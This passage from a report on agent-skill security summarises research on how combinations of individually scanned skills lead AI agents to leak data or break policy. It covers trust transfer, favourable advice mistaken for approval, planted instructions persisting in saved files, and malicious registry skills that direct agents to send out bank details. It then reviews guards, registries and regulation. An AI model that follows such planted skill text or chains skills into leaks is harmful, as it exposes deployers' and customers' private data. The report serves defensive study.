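**Authorisation confusion** occurs when an agent treats advice as permission. Ten models considered 118 risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and personnel. They approved 15.7 percent after reading unrelated text, 27.0 percent after an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0 percent after a skill had given favourable advice that stopped short of approval. The task description involved no chain of skills, so relevant context alone accounted for more than half of the increase from 15.7 to 34.0 percent. On 52 of the requests, Xie and colleagues also tested a skill that reported only plain findings. The models approved 18.4 percent after reading those findings, compared with 14.6 percent after unrelated text and 35.1 percent after the task description. These results mostly show that context easily sways models, whether or not it comes from a skill.

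The table gives the rate of harm, in percent, for the five models that took all three tests:

| Model | Capability flow, ordinary request | Trust transfer, with endorsement | Authorisation confusion, with favourable advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 | 25.2 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4 | 96.5 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0 | 97.8 | 35.0 |
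| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5 | 100.0 | 47.3 |

Opus 4.5 never completed a capability-flow chain after an ordinary request, but it installed the endorsed skill every time. So a firm can't conclude from one kind of test that its model is safe with combinations of skills in general.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found in *CompoSkill* that agents on long professional tasks could link skills into harmful chains even when each skill had passed a scan.

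### The combination or the model

The control in *When Safe Skills Collide* suggests that the danger lies in the model's willingness to comply, while SCR-Bench suggests that it lies in the combination. A simple comparison shows how far apart they are. Let $P_0$ be the rate of harm with no skills, $P_A$ and $P_B$ the rates with one skill, and $P_{AB}$ the rate with both. The effect that only the combination can explain is

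$$D = P_{AB} - \max(P_0, P_A, P_B).$$

For Wang and colleagues' control, $D$ is about $61 - 94 = -33$ percentage points. For capability flow in SCR-Bench, it is $33.6 - 1.4 = 32.2$ points.

The two experiments asked different things of the models. Wang and colleagues openly asked for something harmful, so the request supplied the idea and no skill was necessary. Xie and colleagues made an ordinary request, so the harmful step had to come from the way the agent connected the skills. The results are compatible if both the skills and the model matter. Xie and colleagues write the risk of a particular chain as

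$$r = a \times q,$$

where $a$ is the chance that the agent follows the chain and $q$ is the chance that doing so ends in harm. Without the right skills there may be no chain to follow, and with a cautious model $a$ may be close to zero.

In *CoSA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating the two causes. They wrote 288 ordinary tasks in recruiting, finance, IT and business, and gave each to five models in three host agents. Each task ran twice with the same request, model and permissions, once with the original collection of 49 to 73 skills and once with a few additions, at most 5 percent of the collection. The researchers designed the additions to interact badly with the existing skills, though each addition passed a security scan.

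The share of runs that broke the task's policy rose from 35.0 to 58.5 percent. It rose by 8 to 35 points across all 15 pairings of model and host agent, and GPT-5.6 had the smallest increase in each host. Adding the same number of randomly chosen skills to one host agent, OpenClaw, lowered the rate from 31.9 to 26.4 percent. So the number of skills doesn't explain the increase, and the particular combination matters when the user asks for nothing harmful, though the model still has a large effect on how often harm follows.

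A third of the runs broke the policy even before the additions. Zheng and colleagues can't attribute those violations to combinations of skills, because the main experiment had no condition without skills. Some may have come from a single skill or from the agent's own tools. An earlier stage compared combinations with single skills, but its requests could name the skills to use. An LLM judge decided whether each run in the main experiment broke the policy.

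A better experiment would combine the strengths of these studies. For the firm's two skills, it could put a unique marker in the sales figures and check whether the marker reached any outside address by any route. The agent would keep the same tools and permissions throughout, but its skills would vary: none, the file skill alone, the exchange-rate skill alone, both together, or two unrelated skills. The experiment would test several models, running each condition many times with an ordinary request and many times with a request to leak the figures.

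If the combination of skills is the cause, the marker should get out most often with the risky pair, even when the request is ordinary. If the cause is the model's willingness to comply, the request and the model should matter a lot and the installed skills very little. Current evidence suggests that the combination matters most for accidents and planted text, and that willingness matters most when users ask for harm.

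### The cost of checking combinations

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A company with 50 skills has

$$\binom{50}{2} = 1{,}225 \text{ pairs} \quad\text{and}\quad \binom{50}{3} = 19{,}600 \text{ triples}.$$

When one skill changes, the 49 pairs that contain it need another look, as do 1,176 triples. The average SkillDetonate run took 153 seconds for a single skill. At that rate, one run per combination on one machine would take:

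| Combinations to test | Number | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 1,225 | 52 hours |
| All triples | 19,600 | 35 days |
| Pairs reopened by one update | 49 | 2 hours |
| Triples reopened by one update | 1,176 | 50 hours |

A serious audit would take longer than these times, since each combination would need several tasks and several runs of each task. If every skill changed once a year, the company would have about one update a week. It could probably keep up with testing the pairs but would struggle with the triples. A registry could not test even the pairs. ClawHub had 10,700 skills in early 2026, which form about 57 million pairs, and testing them all would take one machine about 280 years.

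Checking a list of capabilities takes far less computation than running an agent. Once SkillReact has extracted the capabilities, it can compare a new skill with an installed collection in under a thousandth of a second. Spera describes a method whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of capabilities and rules, and which can update its answer when a rule changes. The results of both methods depend on the quality of the capability lists they receive.

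### Rules for the whole set

A rule for the whole installed set would have caught the firm's mistake. Wang and colleagues propose a check at installation that merges the new skill's capabilities with those of the skills already installed. It blocks the installation if the new skill would create a forbidden combination in their most serious category, and warns the user about any other new forbidden combination. A second report lists the skills responsible, so a person can judge whether the danger is real.

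This check handles any number of skills, so it would also catch the three skills that can together change bank details, approve a bill and pay it. It works poorly for common capabilities. In the ClawHub sample, 70.5 percent of skills showed signs of outgoing network access and 45.6 percent showed signs of file reading. Five skills drawn at random would include both capabilities about 95 percent of the time. Because the check warns only about new matches, the firm would get one warning early on and then none, however many more file and network skills it installed.

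The firm should therefore reserve these rules for a few serious combinations that it can avoid. It can realistically bar an agent that can change bank details from also making payments, but barring every agent that reads files from using the network would rule out much ordinary work.

### Separate sessions

Running skills in separate sessions limits what each skill can reach. It also reduces the number of combinations to test, since skills that never share a session can't interact directly.

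Skills that run in separate conversations can still interact through files. *Runaway Reaction*'s one-way result doesn't depend on both skills running in the same conversation. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) examines how a malicious skill's influence can survive in a saved file after the conversation history is reset. A later agent with different skills may then act on that file.

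The same paper proposes restoring a record of a file's origin when an agent reads it, and reviewing risky actions before they happen. For exchange rates, the firm could more simply send the session with network access only two currency codes and accept only a number back, which leaves little room for a leak or a hidden instruction. Free text, such as a summary, would need closer control.

### Tracking data and permission

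Zheng and colleagues' guard tracks information between skills. Before an agent sends data out, makes a lasting change or runs code, the guard checks where the information came from, whether it may go to that destination, and whether anyone authorised this action on this target. Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and a model interprets unclear text. For the firm, the guard could allow a request containing a currency code and block one containing a sales figure, even though both requests use the same two skills.

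On 72 recruiting tasks with five models in OpenClaw, the guard reduced policy violations from 65.3 to 6.7 percent of runs. On similar tasks where the necessary permission existed, agents properly completed almost as many with the guard (65.0 percent) as without it (66.7 percent). The guard wrongly blocked an action in 3.3 percent of those runs.

This is the most promising result for any remedy, but it probably overstates how well the guard would work elsewhere. The researchers designed the guard after studying the same kinds of failure they tested it on, and they used only one host agent and one line of work. The guard directly stopped 115 of the 360 runs, while 24 ended in a violation. In the other 221, the agent took no effective risky action, so the guard had nothing to stop. Leaks were harder to prevent than other harms, and 11.7 percent of the data-leak runs still ended in a violation.

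Such a guard also needs a record of which information is private and who can authorise what. The firm can quickly label its payroll folder, but it may not have written down who is allowed to see a draft sales report. Labels can also get lost, for instance when a skill turns a table of figures into a sentence.

### Auditing again after a change

The firm does not need to retest all 49 affected pairs after every change. If an update only corrects spelling in the exchange-rate skill, a short review of the altered lines should be enough. If the update lets the skill save its results to a shared folder, the firm should look for other skills that read that folder and test those pairs first. Comparing capability lists before and after the update would show the new ability to save files, but it would not show a new sentence telling the agent to include more detail in each request.

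A new model requires more retesting than a new version of one skill, because a pair of skills that is harmless with one model can be dangerous with another. All 1,225 pairs need to be tested again, and a new host agent may require the same. The company could start with the combinations its agent uses, which it can find in its logs. If only 30 pairs had ever shared a session, testing each once would take about an hour and a quarter.

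## Who is responsible for a skill, and which rules exist

The firm can test which skills are safe together on its own agent, but it can't sign the publisher's releases, remove a harmful skill from a registry or disable copies on other firms' machines. Others have to do those jobs, and some have explicitly declined.

### A framework in draft

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation known for its lists of common software security flaws, describes ten risks of skills, with countermeasures for each, in its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026). The ninth risk, "No Governance", concerns companies where developers install skills with a one-line command while the security team has no list of them, no approval procedure and no way to revoke them. In one scenario, a developer leaves the company and a skill she installed keeps running with her credentials.

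Governance frameworks for skills do exist. OWASP provides one, which recommends, for example, an inventory that records each skill's name, version, hash, installation date, installer and last scan. Jiang and colleagues provide another with their four mechanisms and trust tiers. But the frameworks written specifically for skills appear to be drafts, research proposals or one company's procedures, and nobody has to follow them.

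OWASP's list is unfinished. It comes from an "incubator" project, and the June 2026 edition is version 0.5, although OWASP had labelled the project's web page version 1.0 in March. A company that adopts the list should record which text it is using.

The list includes a proposed Universal Skill Format, with fields for permissions, allowed network addresses, a risk tier, scan results, a signature and a content hash. These fields would fill many of the gaps in the Agent Skills format. But publishers would write the risk tier and scan results themselves, and OWASP lists falsified risk tiers as a form of attack. The hash is supposed to cover the whole package but is stored inside it, so every installer would have to exclude the hash field in the same way when computing it. OWASP's sample program for checking a signature reads only one file, so it would miss a change to a bundled script.

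### Six duties, four parties

OWASP divides responsibility among publishers, platform operators and users. Publishers should sign their skills, request few permissions, document what the skills do and fix flaws. Platform operators should scan skills, verify publishers' identities and remove malicious skills quickly. Users should choose trusted publishers and periodically review what they have installed.

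"Platform operator" covers both the registry and the maker of the host agent, which are often different organisations with different powers. A registry can stop serving the invoice skill, but only the host agent can disable an installed copy. The division below therefore separates the two, making four parties in total. It also covers responsibility for harm, which OWASP's lists leave out.

| Duty | Publisher | Registry | Host-agent maker | Deployer |
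| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish | Signs each release and declares what it needs | Checks the publisher's identity and keeps releases unchanged | Installs exactly the release requested | Chooses the source |
| Review | Tests the skill on common models | Scans every upload | Shows the results before installation | Tests the skill with its own model and other skills |
| Notify | Explains flaws and changes | Passes warnings on | Displays them when the skill loads | Tells its staff and affected customers |
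| Withdraw | Names a successor or a safe version | Stops serving the skill and lists its hash | Disables installed copies | Replaces exposed passwords and finds edited copies |
| Keep records | Keeps a history of changes | Keeps every release and status change | Logs which skills loaded and what the agent did | Keeps an inventory and its approvals |
| Answer for harm | For false statements and careless errors | For ignoring credible reports | For controls that don't work as advertised | For the access it granted and how it used the skill |

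*After the Party* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw registry, supports keeping these jobs separate. It argues that metadata helps people find a skill, a review examines its files, the host's policy limits what it can do, and run-time records show what it did. Combining these into one trust score hides which jobs anyone has done. For example, the invoice skill might score well for its complete documentation even if nobody had ever run it.

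Responsibility for harm is the hardest duty to divide, because several parties can contribute to one mistake. If the agent pays a bill twice, the publisher may have written an ambiguous instruction, the host may have skipped an approval prompt, and the firm may have given the agent access to payments it didn't need. Under the last row of the table, each party answers for what it controlled. That seems fair, but it requires good records, and a volunteer who gave the skill away may be unable to pay for the damage.

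### What registries accept

Three services for finding or installing skills and servers show how far practice differs from this division.

| Duty | ClawHub | Official MCP Registry | GitHub, with `gh skill` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish | Hosts the files | Checks control of the server's name and requires a unique version | Hosts the repository and offers optional immutable releases |
| Review | Scans every upload and rescans active skills daily | Leaves security scanning to package registries and other catalogues | Disclaims it, warning that it doesn't verify skills |
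| Notify | Puts warnings on suspicious skills | Lets publishers attach a status and a message | Shows available updates when the user checks |
| Withdraw | Blocks malicious skills and hides banned publishers' skills | Can mark a server deleted, but not for security vulnerabilities alone | Lets publishers delete releases and can remove malware |
| Keep records | Keeps versions | Normally keeps the metadata of deleted servers | Records the source and tree hash in the installed skill |

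ClawHub accepts the most responsibility for review, which it took on after the ClawHavoc attack. The MCP Registry's approach is defensible for an index that doesn't hold the code, but each party could assume that another has done the scanning. GitHub says openly that the person installing a skill is responsible for reviewing it.

None of these duties is a promise to compensate anyone. GitHub's general terms make users responsible for what they post, provide the service "as is" and limit the company's liability. The MIT licence, which many open-source authors use, also disclaims warranties and the author's liability. Courts may not enforce every clause, but a firm that installs a free skill should expect to bear any loss it causes unless a law or a separate contract makes someone else liable.

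### The eight proposed primitives

Li proposes eight primitives, or basic mechanisms, that a defensible deployment of skills would need. The table compares them with the products and research described so far. "Offered in part" means at least one product provides part of the mechanism.

| Primitive | What it does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admission scanner | Combines pattern rules, a model's judgement, a sandbox run and a check of the source repository | Offered in part, by ClawHub and NVIDIA among others |
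| Semantic registry monitor | Looks for descriptions written to manipulate which skill an agent finds and selects | Only proposed |
| Package manifest | Lists dependencies, permissions, bundled models, network addresses and tools | Offered in part; the Agent Skills format standardises only an experimental tool list |
| Invocation audit | Decides whether a skill should run for this particular request | Offered in part, by Google's semantic governance policies |
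| Run-time containment | Limits files, network access, program output and bundled models | Offered in part, mostly for files and network access |
| Provenance log | Records every addition, revision, merger, split and deletion in a library | Only proposed, with research prototypes |
| Policy and domain release gate | Applies rules for sensitive uses, such as medicine, before release | Only proposed as a general mechanism; some publishers test their own skills |
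| Market governance | Handles ownership, takedowns, repairs, abandoned repositories and disclosure to users | Offered in part, mainly takedowns |

None of the eight is fully standardised. Products offer parts of five, and the other three exist only as proposals or prototypes. For example, the SkillWiki system of Huang and colleagues comes close to a provenance log because it lets users inspect a skill's ancestry, dependencies and past runs.

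Containment has to cover program output because a script can print a password during debugging, and the host agent may then pass that output to the model. Li cites a study of 17,022 skills that found credential leaks or related flaws in 520, about 3 percent. Debug logging accounted for 73.5 percent of the vulnerabilities. Blocking only the script's network access wouldn't help, since the password would already be in the model's context.

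The release gate addresses skills that work as described but shouldn't be available for that use. Li reports that researchers classed 4,858 of 98,440 collected skills as harmful in this sense, and a malware scanner might pass all of them. In another study, 57.3 percent of 75 medical research skills fell below the standard for even limited release. The automated audit agreed only modestly with experts (0.449, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a medical registry couldn't yet leave the release decision to software.

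For the host's enforcement of a manifest, Badhe and colleagues express the basic rule as

$$\mathcal{A}(x_t, g) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{T}_s \subseteq \mathcal{T}_{\text{permitted}}(x_t).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x_t, g) = 1$ means that skill $s$ activates in the agent's current state $x_t$ for goal $g$. It may activate only if every tool in its declared set, $\mathcal{T}_s$, is permitted at that moment. The invoice skill couldn't start if it declared a payment tool that the firm had blocked. The host must also block any tool the skill never declared.

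*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) proposes a related record called a semantic SBOM. An ordinary SBOM (software bill of materials) lists a program's components. A semantic SBOM would declare a skill's field of use, the models it works with and the tools it can call, and the host would enforce these declarations when loading the skill. Li's package manifest doesn't list compatible models, although a skill's effect varies from model to model.

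Li's list covers takedowns and records of deletions, but it has no separate mechanism for retiring a skill that is merely outdated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) does include retirement, alongside provenance, permission limits and checks for contamination, on the grounds that a growing library would otherwise accumulate risk.

### Official guidance and drafts

Government cybersecurity agencies have mostly addressed agents as a whole. On May 1, 2026, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance has 30 pages and over 100 recommendations, and treats untested third-party software as a security risk. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, lists managing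 third-party components as one of the guidance's five areas of practice. A skill written by a stranger is a third-party component, so this advice applies to it even without a chapter on skills.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre summarised the guidance for organisations. It wants a deployer to decide in advance who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The centre also points to ETSI EN 304 223, an international standard with practices such as limiting privileges and understanding dependencies. These are good questions for the firm, but they all concern the deployer and don't establish whether a registry must warn the firm about a bad skill.

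The agencies advise prioritising "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. For skills, reversibility would mean keeping an earlier tested version and being able to stop the current one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing more detailed material. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports voluntary industry standards, open protocols and research on agent identity. In a request for information that closed on March 9, NIST asked how to constrain and monitor what agents can access. OWASP calls the request a formal acknowledgement that agent security governance is unsolved, but a request for information is weak evidence of that.

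*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they would give every agent its own accountable identity, limited and revocable access, and a tamper-evident record of its actions. Organisations are to apply the principles according to the data, tools and skills the agent can use. Skills therefore affect how strictly a firm should control its agent, but they don't get identities of their own. NIST accepts that current technology can't fully meet every principle, and a practical guide is still to come.

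Skills can easily fall between categories, as another October document shows. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. US agencies now call AI "super intelligence" under an executive order. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers. It defines a control incident as one with significant uninstructed actions, and excludes actions directed by the operator or an "adversarial source".

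A malicious invoice skill that told the agent to send out bank details would apparently fall outside that definition and count as an ordinary attack. An honest publisher's mistaken instruction is harder to classify, because the publisher is neither the operator nor an adversary. NIST also plans to update its general incident guidance to cover agents and the AI supply chain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That update could settle how to classify such mistakes.

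Common terms would help too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) presents a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, and NIST is accepting comments on it until December 18.

Two industry foundations maintain relevant specifications. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) hosts SLSA and the signing format that NVIDIA uses for its skills, both of which cover only origin and integrity. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took over MCP in December 2025. MCP's lifecycle policy doesn't cover skills, and Anthropic still maintained the Agent Skills format in August 2026. Putting MCP and the Agent Skills format under one foundation might make coordination easier, but it wouldn't by itself determine who withdraws a bad skill.

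### European law

The guidance above is voluntary. Two European Union regulations are binding, but neither mentions agent skills, so whether and how they apply to skills is open to interpretation.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected hardware supplied commercially on the EU market. It entered into force on December 10, 2024. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. The main duties, including secure design and vulnerability handling, apply from December 11, 2027.

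The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and applies in stages. Duties for makers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Under a July 2026 amendment, duties for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

The following table gives a plausible reading of both acts, which no court appears to have tested for skills:

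| Case | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A volunteer's free, open-source skill | Outside the act if the author doesn't monetise it | Probably not an AI system by itself, since it supplies instructions or code to one |
| A company's commercial skill with scripts | Probably a product, so the company has a manufacturer's duties | A component; if used in a high-risk system, its supplier may have to give the system's provider information under a written agreement |
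| A registry that only hosts skills | Hosting alone doesn't make it a distributor | Probably no specific duties unless it also provides or deploys an AI system |
| A registry that sells skills | May have a distributor's duties, or a manufacturer's if it sells them under its own name | As above |

A company that gives away a skill to support a paid product may still be supplying it commercially. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, so a Python script clearly qualifies, but a page of English instructions may not, even though an agent carries it out much as a computer runs a program. If prose falls outside the definition, a publisher could move a risky step from a script into SKILL.md and avoid duties that would otherwise apply.

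The host-agent maker, whose commercial program is ordinary software, has the clearest duties. From December 2027, it must exercise due diligence over the components it builds in, including open-source ones. This would cover skills it ships with the product, but probably not skills the user adds later. The reporting duty already applies to products sold before the act's main duties begin. If attackers were exploiting a flaw like Plugin4Shell in a host agent sold in Europe, its maker would have to report it. But a skill that misused access the user knowingly granted might not reveal any vulnerability in the host.

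Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the duties of its provider, such as risk management and technical documentation. The invoice skill is unlikely to be high-risk, but a skill that ranks job applicants could turn the firm's general-purpose agent into a high-risk recruitment system. Installing that skill, which may be only a short text file, could therefore change the firm's legal duties more than updating the agent would.

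Compensation falls under separate rules, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and its recitals exclude mere information, so it is again uncertain whether it covers skills written in prose. People can claim under it for injuries and certain other losses, but a company that paid a supplier's bill twice would have to rely on its contracts or national law.

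### American state laws

The best-known recent state laws on advanced AI cover only model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also applies to large developers of frontier models and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Someone who writes an invoice skill trains no model, so neither law would apply to the skill.

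Some other laws apply to the people who use AI. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging crime. It could apply to someone who builds an agent with a skill for that purpose, but it doesn't require anyone to review or withdraw skills.

California's AB 316 matters more for an ordinary accident. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Californian firm whose agent sent a supplier's bank details to a stranger couldn't just blame the agent. It could still argue that the skill's publisher was at fault, but it would then need to show which version was running and what it contained.

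### Curated stores, open registries and private catalogues

Because there are so few binding rules, who checks a skill depends largely on where a deployer gets it. A curated store admits only skills its operator has reviewed. An open registry accepts skills from nearly anyone, but could share warnings with other registries. A private catalogue contains only skills that one deployer has approved.

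Curated stores suit small firms that can't review skills themselves. The operator can verify publishers, apply the same checks to every skill and expel offenders. NVIDIA's verified skills are a narrow example, in which the company vouches for skills for its own products. Curated stores have limited capacity for careful review, so publishers may have to wait to release an urgent fix.

A store can also lock in its customers. If its approvals and permission settings work in only one host agent, a firm that switches products has to repeat its reviews. OWASP gives the example of a skill marked as destructive that loses this warning, without notice, when someone moves it to a platform with no field for risk tiers. The store's operator may have little reason to fix this, since the danger discourages customers from leaving. A shared review format would reduce the problem, provided that the new host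 enforced the same limits.

Strict entry rules also burden volunteer authors. OWASP wants registries to reject unsigned skills, and it wants publishers to document their skills, disclose their data practices and keep fixing flaws. A software company can handle that work, but an accounts clerk sharing a useful approval rule might give up. The registry could sign submissions itself and write the permission list from a scan, so that the author only has to confirm what the skill is for. The registry would then be responsible for any mistakes it made in that list.

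Open registries burden authors less and make it easier to change host agents. The argument for shared advisories comes from attacks that crossed between registries. According to OWASP, the same attackers published malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, and neither platform shared its scanning results with the other. A common feed would have let a detection on one registry trigger a check on the other.

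Some evidence suggests that registries act on warnings. Li reports that 93.6 percent (about 147) of the 157 malicious skills confirmed in the study by Yi Liu and colleagues were removed after researchers disclosed them. This is little evidence of how quickly registries would handle routine reports from unknown users, and somebody also has to pay for the investigations.

Private catalogues give the deployer the most control. OWASP recommends that companies host approved skills internally, require approval for updates and track every installation. A company can test each skill with its own model, data and other skills, which no public registry can do. It can also keep the catalogue small. Li cites a controlled experiment in which agents chose the right skill 96 to 98 percent of the time from libraries of 16 to 32 skills, but only 78 percent of the time from 128 skills and 64 percent from 256.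 The figures depend on how the agent searches, but removing unused skills could improve performance as well as security.

*Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes how such a catalogue could work without a person approving every action. The host agent enforces each skill's own permissions and automatically records the inputs, actions and results. Skills also contain validators, which are scripts that check whether the agent followed company rules. This works well when the company writes both the skill and its validator. If an outside publisher supplies both, the company should write its own validator, because the publisher would otherwise be checking its own work.

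The deployer pays for a private catalogue. A bank can employ people to maintain one, but a small firm might approve twenty skills and then fall behind on security fixes. Many companies would repeat the same reviews without learning from one another. The firm in the invoice example could limit the work by approving only the skills it needs, taking them from an open registry and checking shared advisories each day. It might pay its accounting-software supplier to maintain the invoice skill, under a contract that sets a deadline for warnings and states who pays for mistakes.
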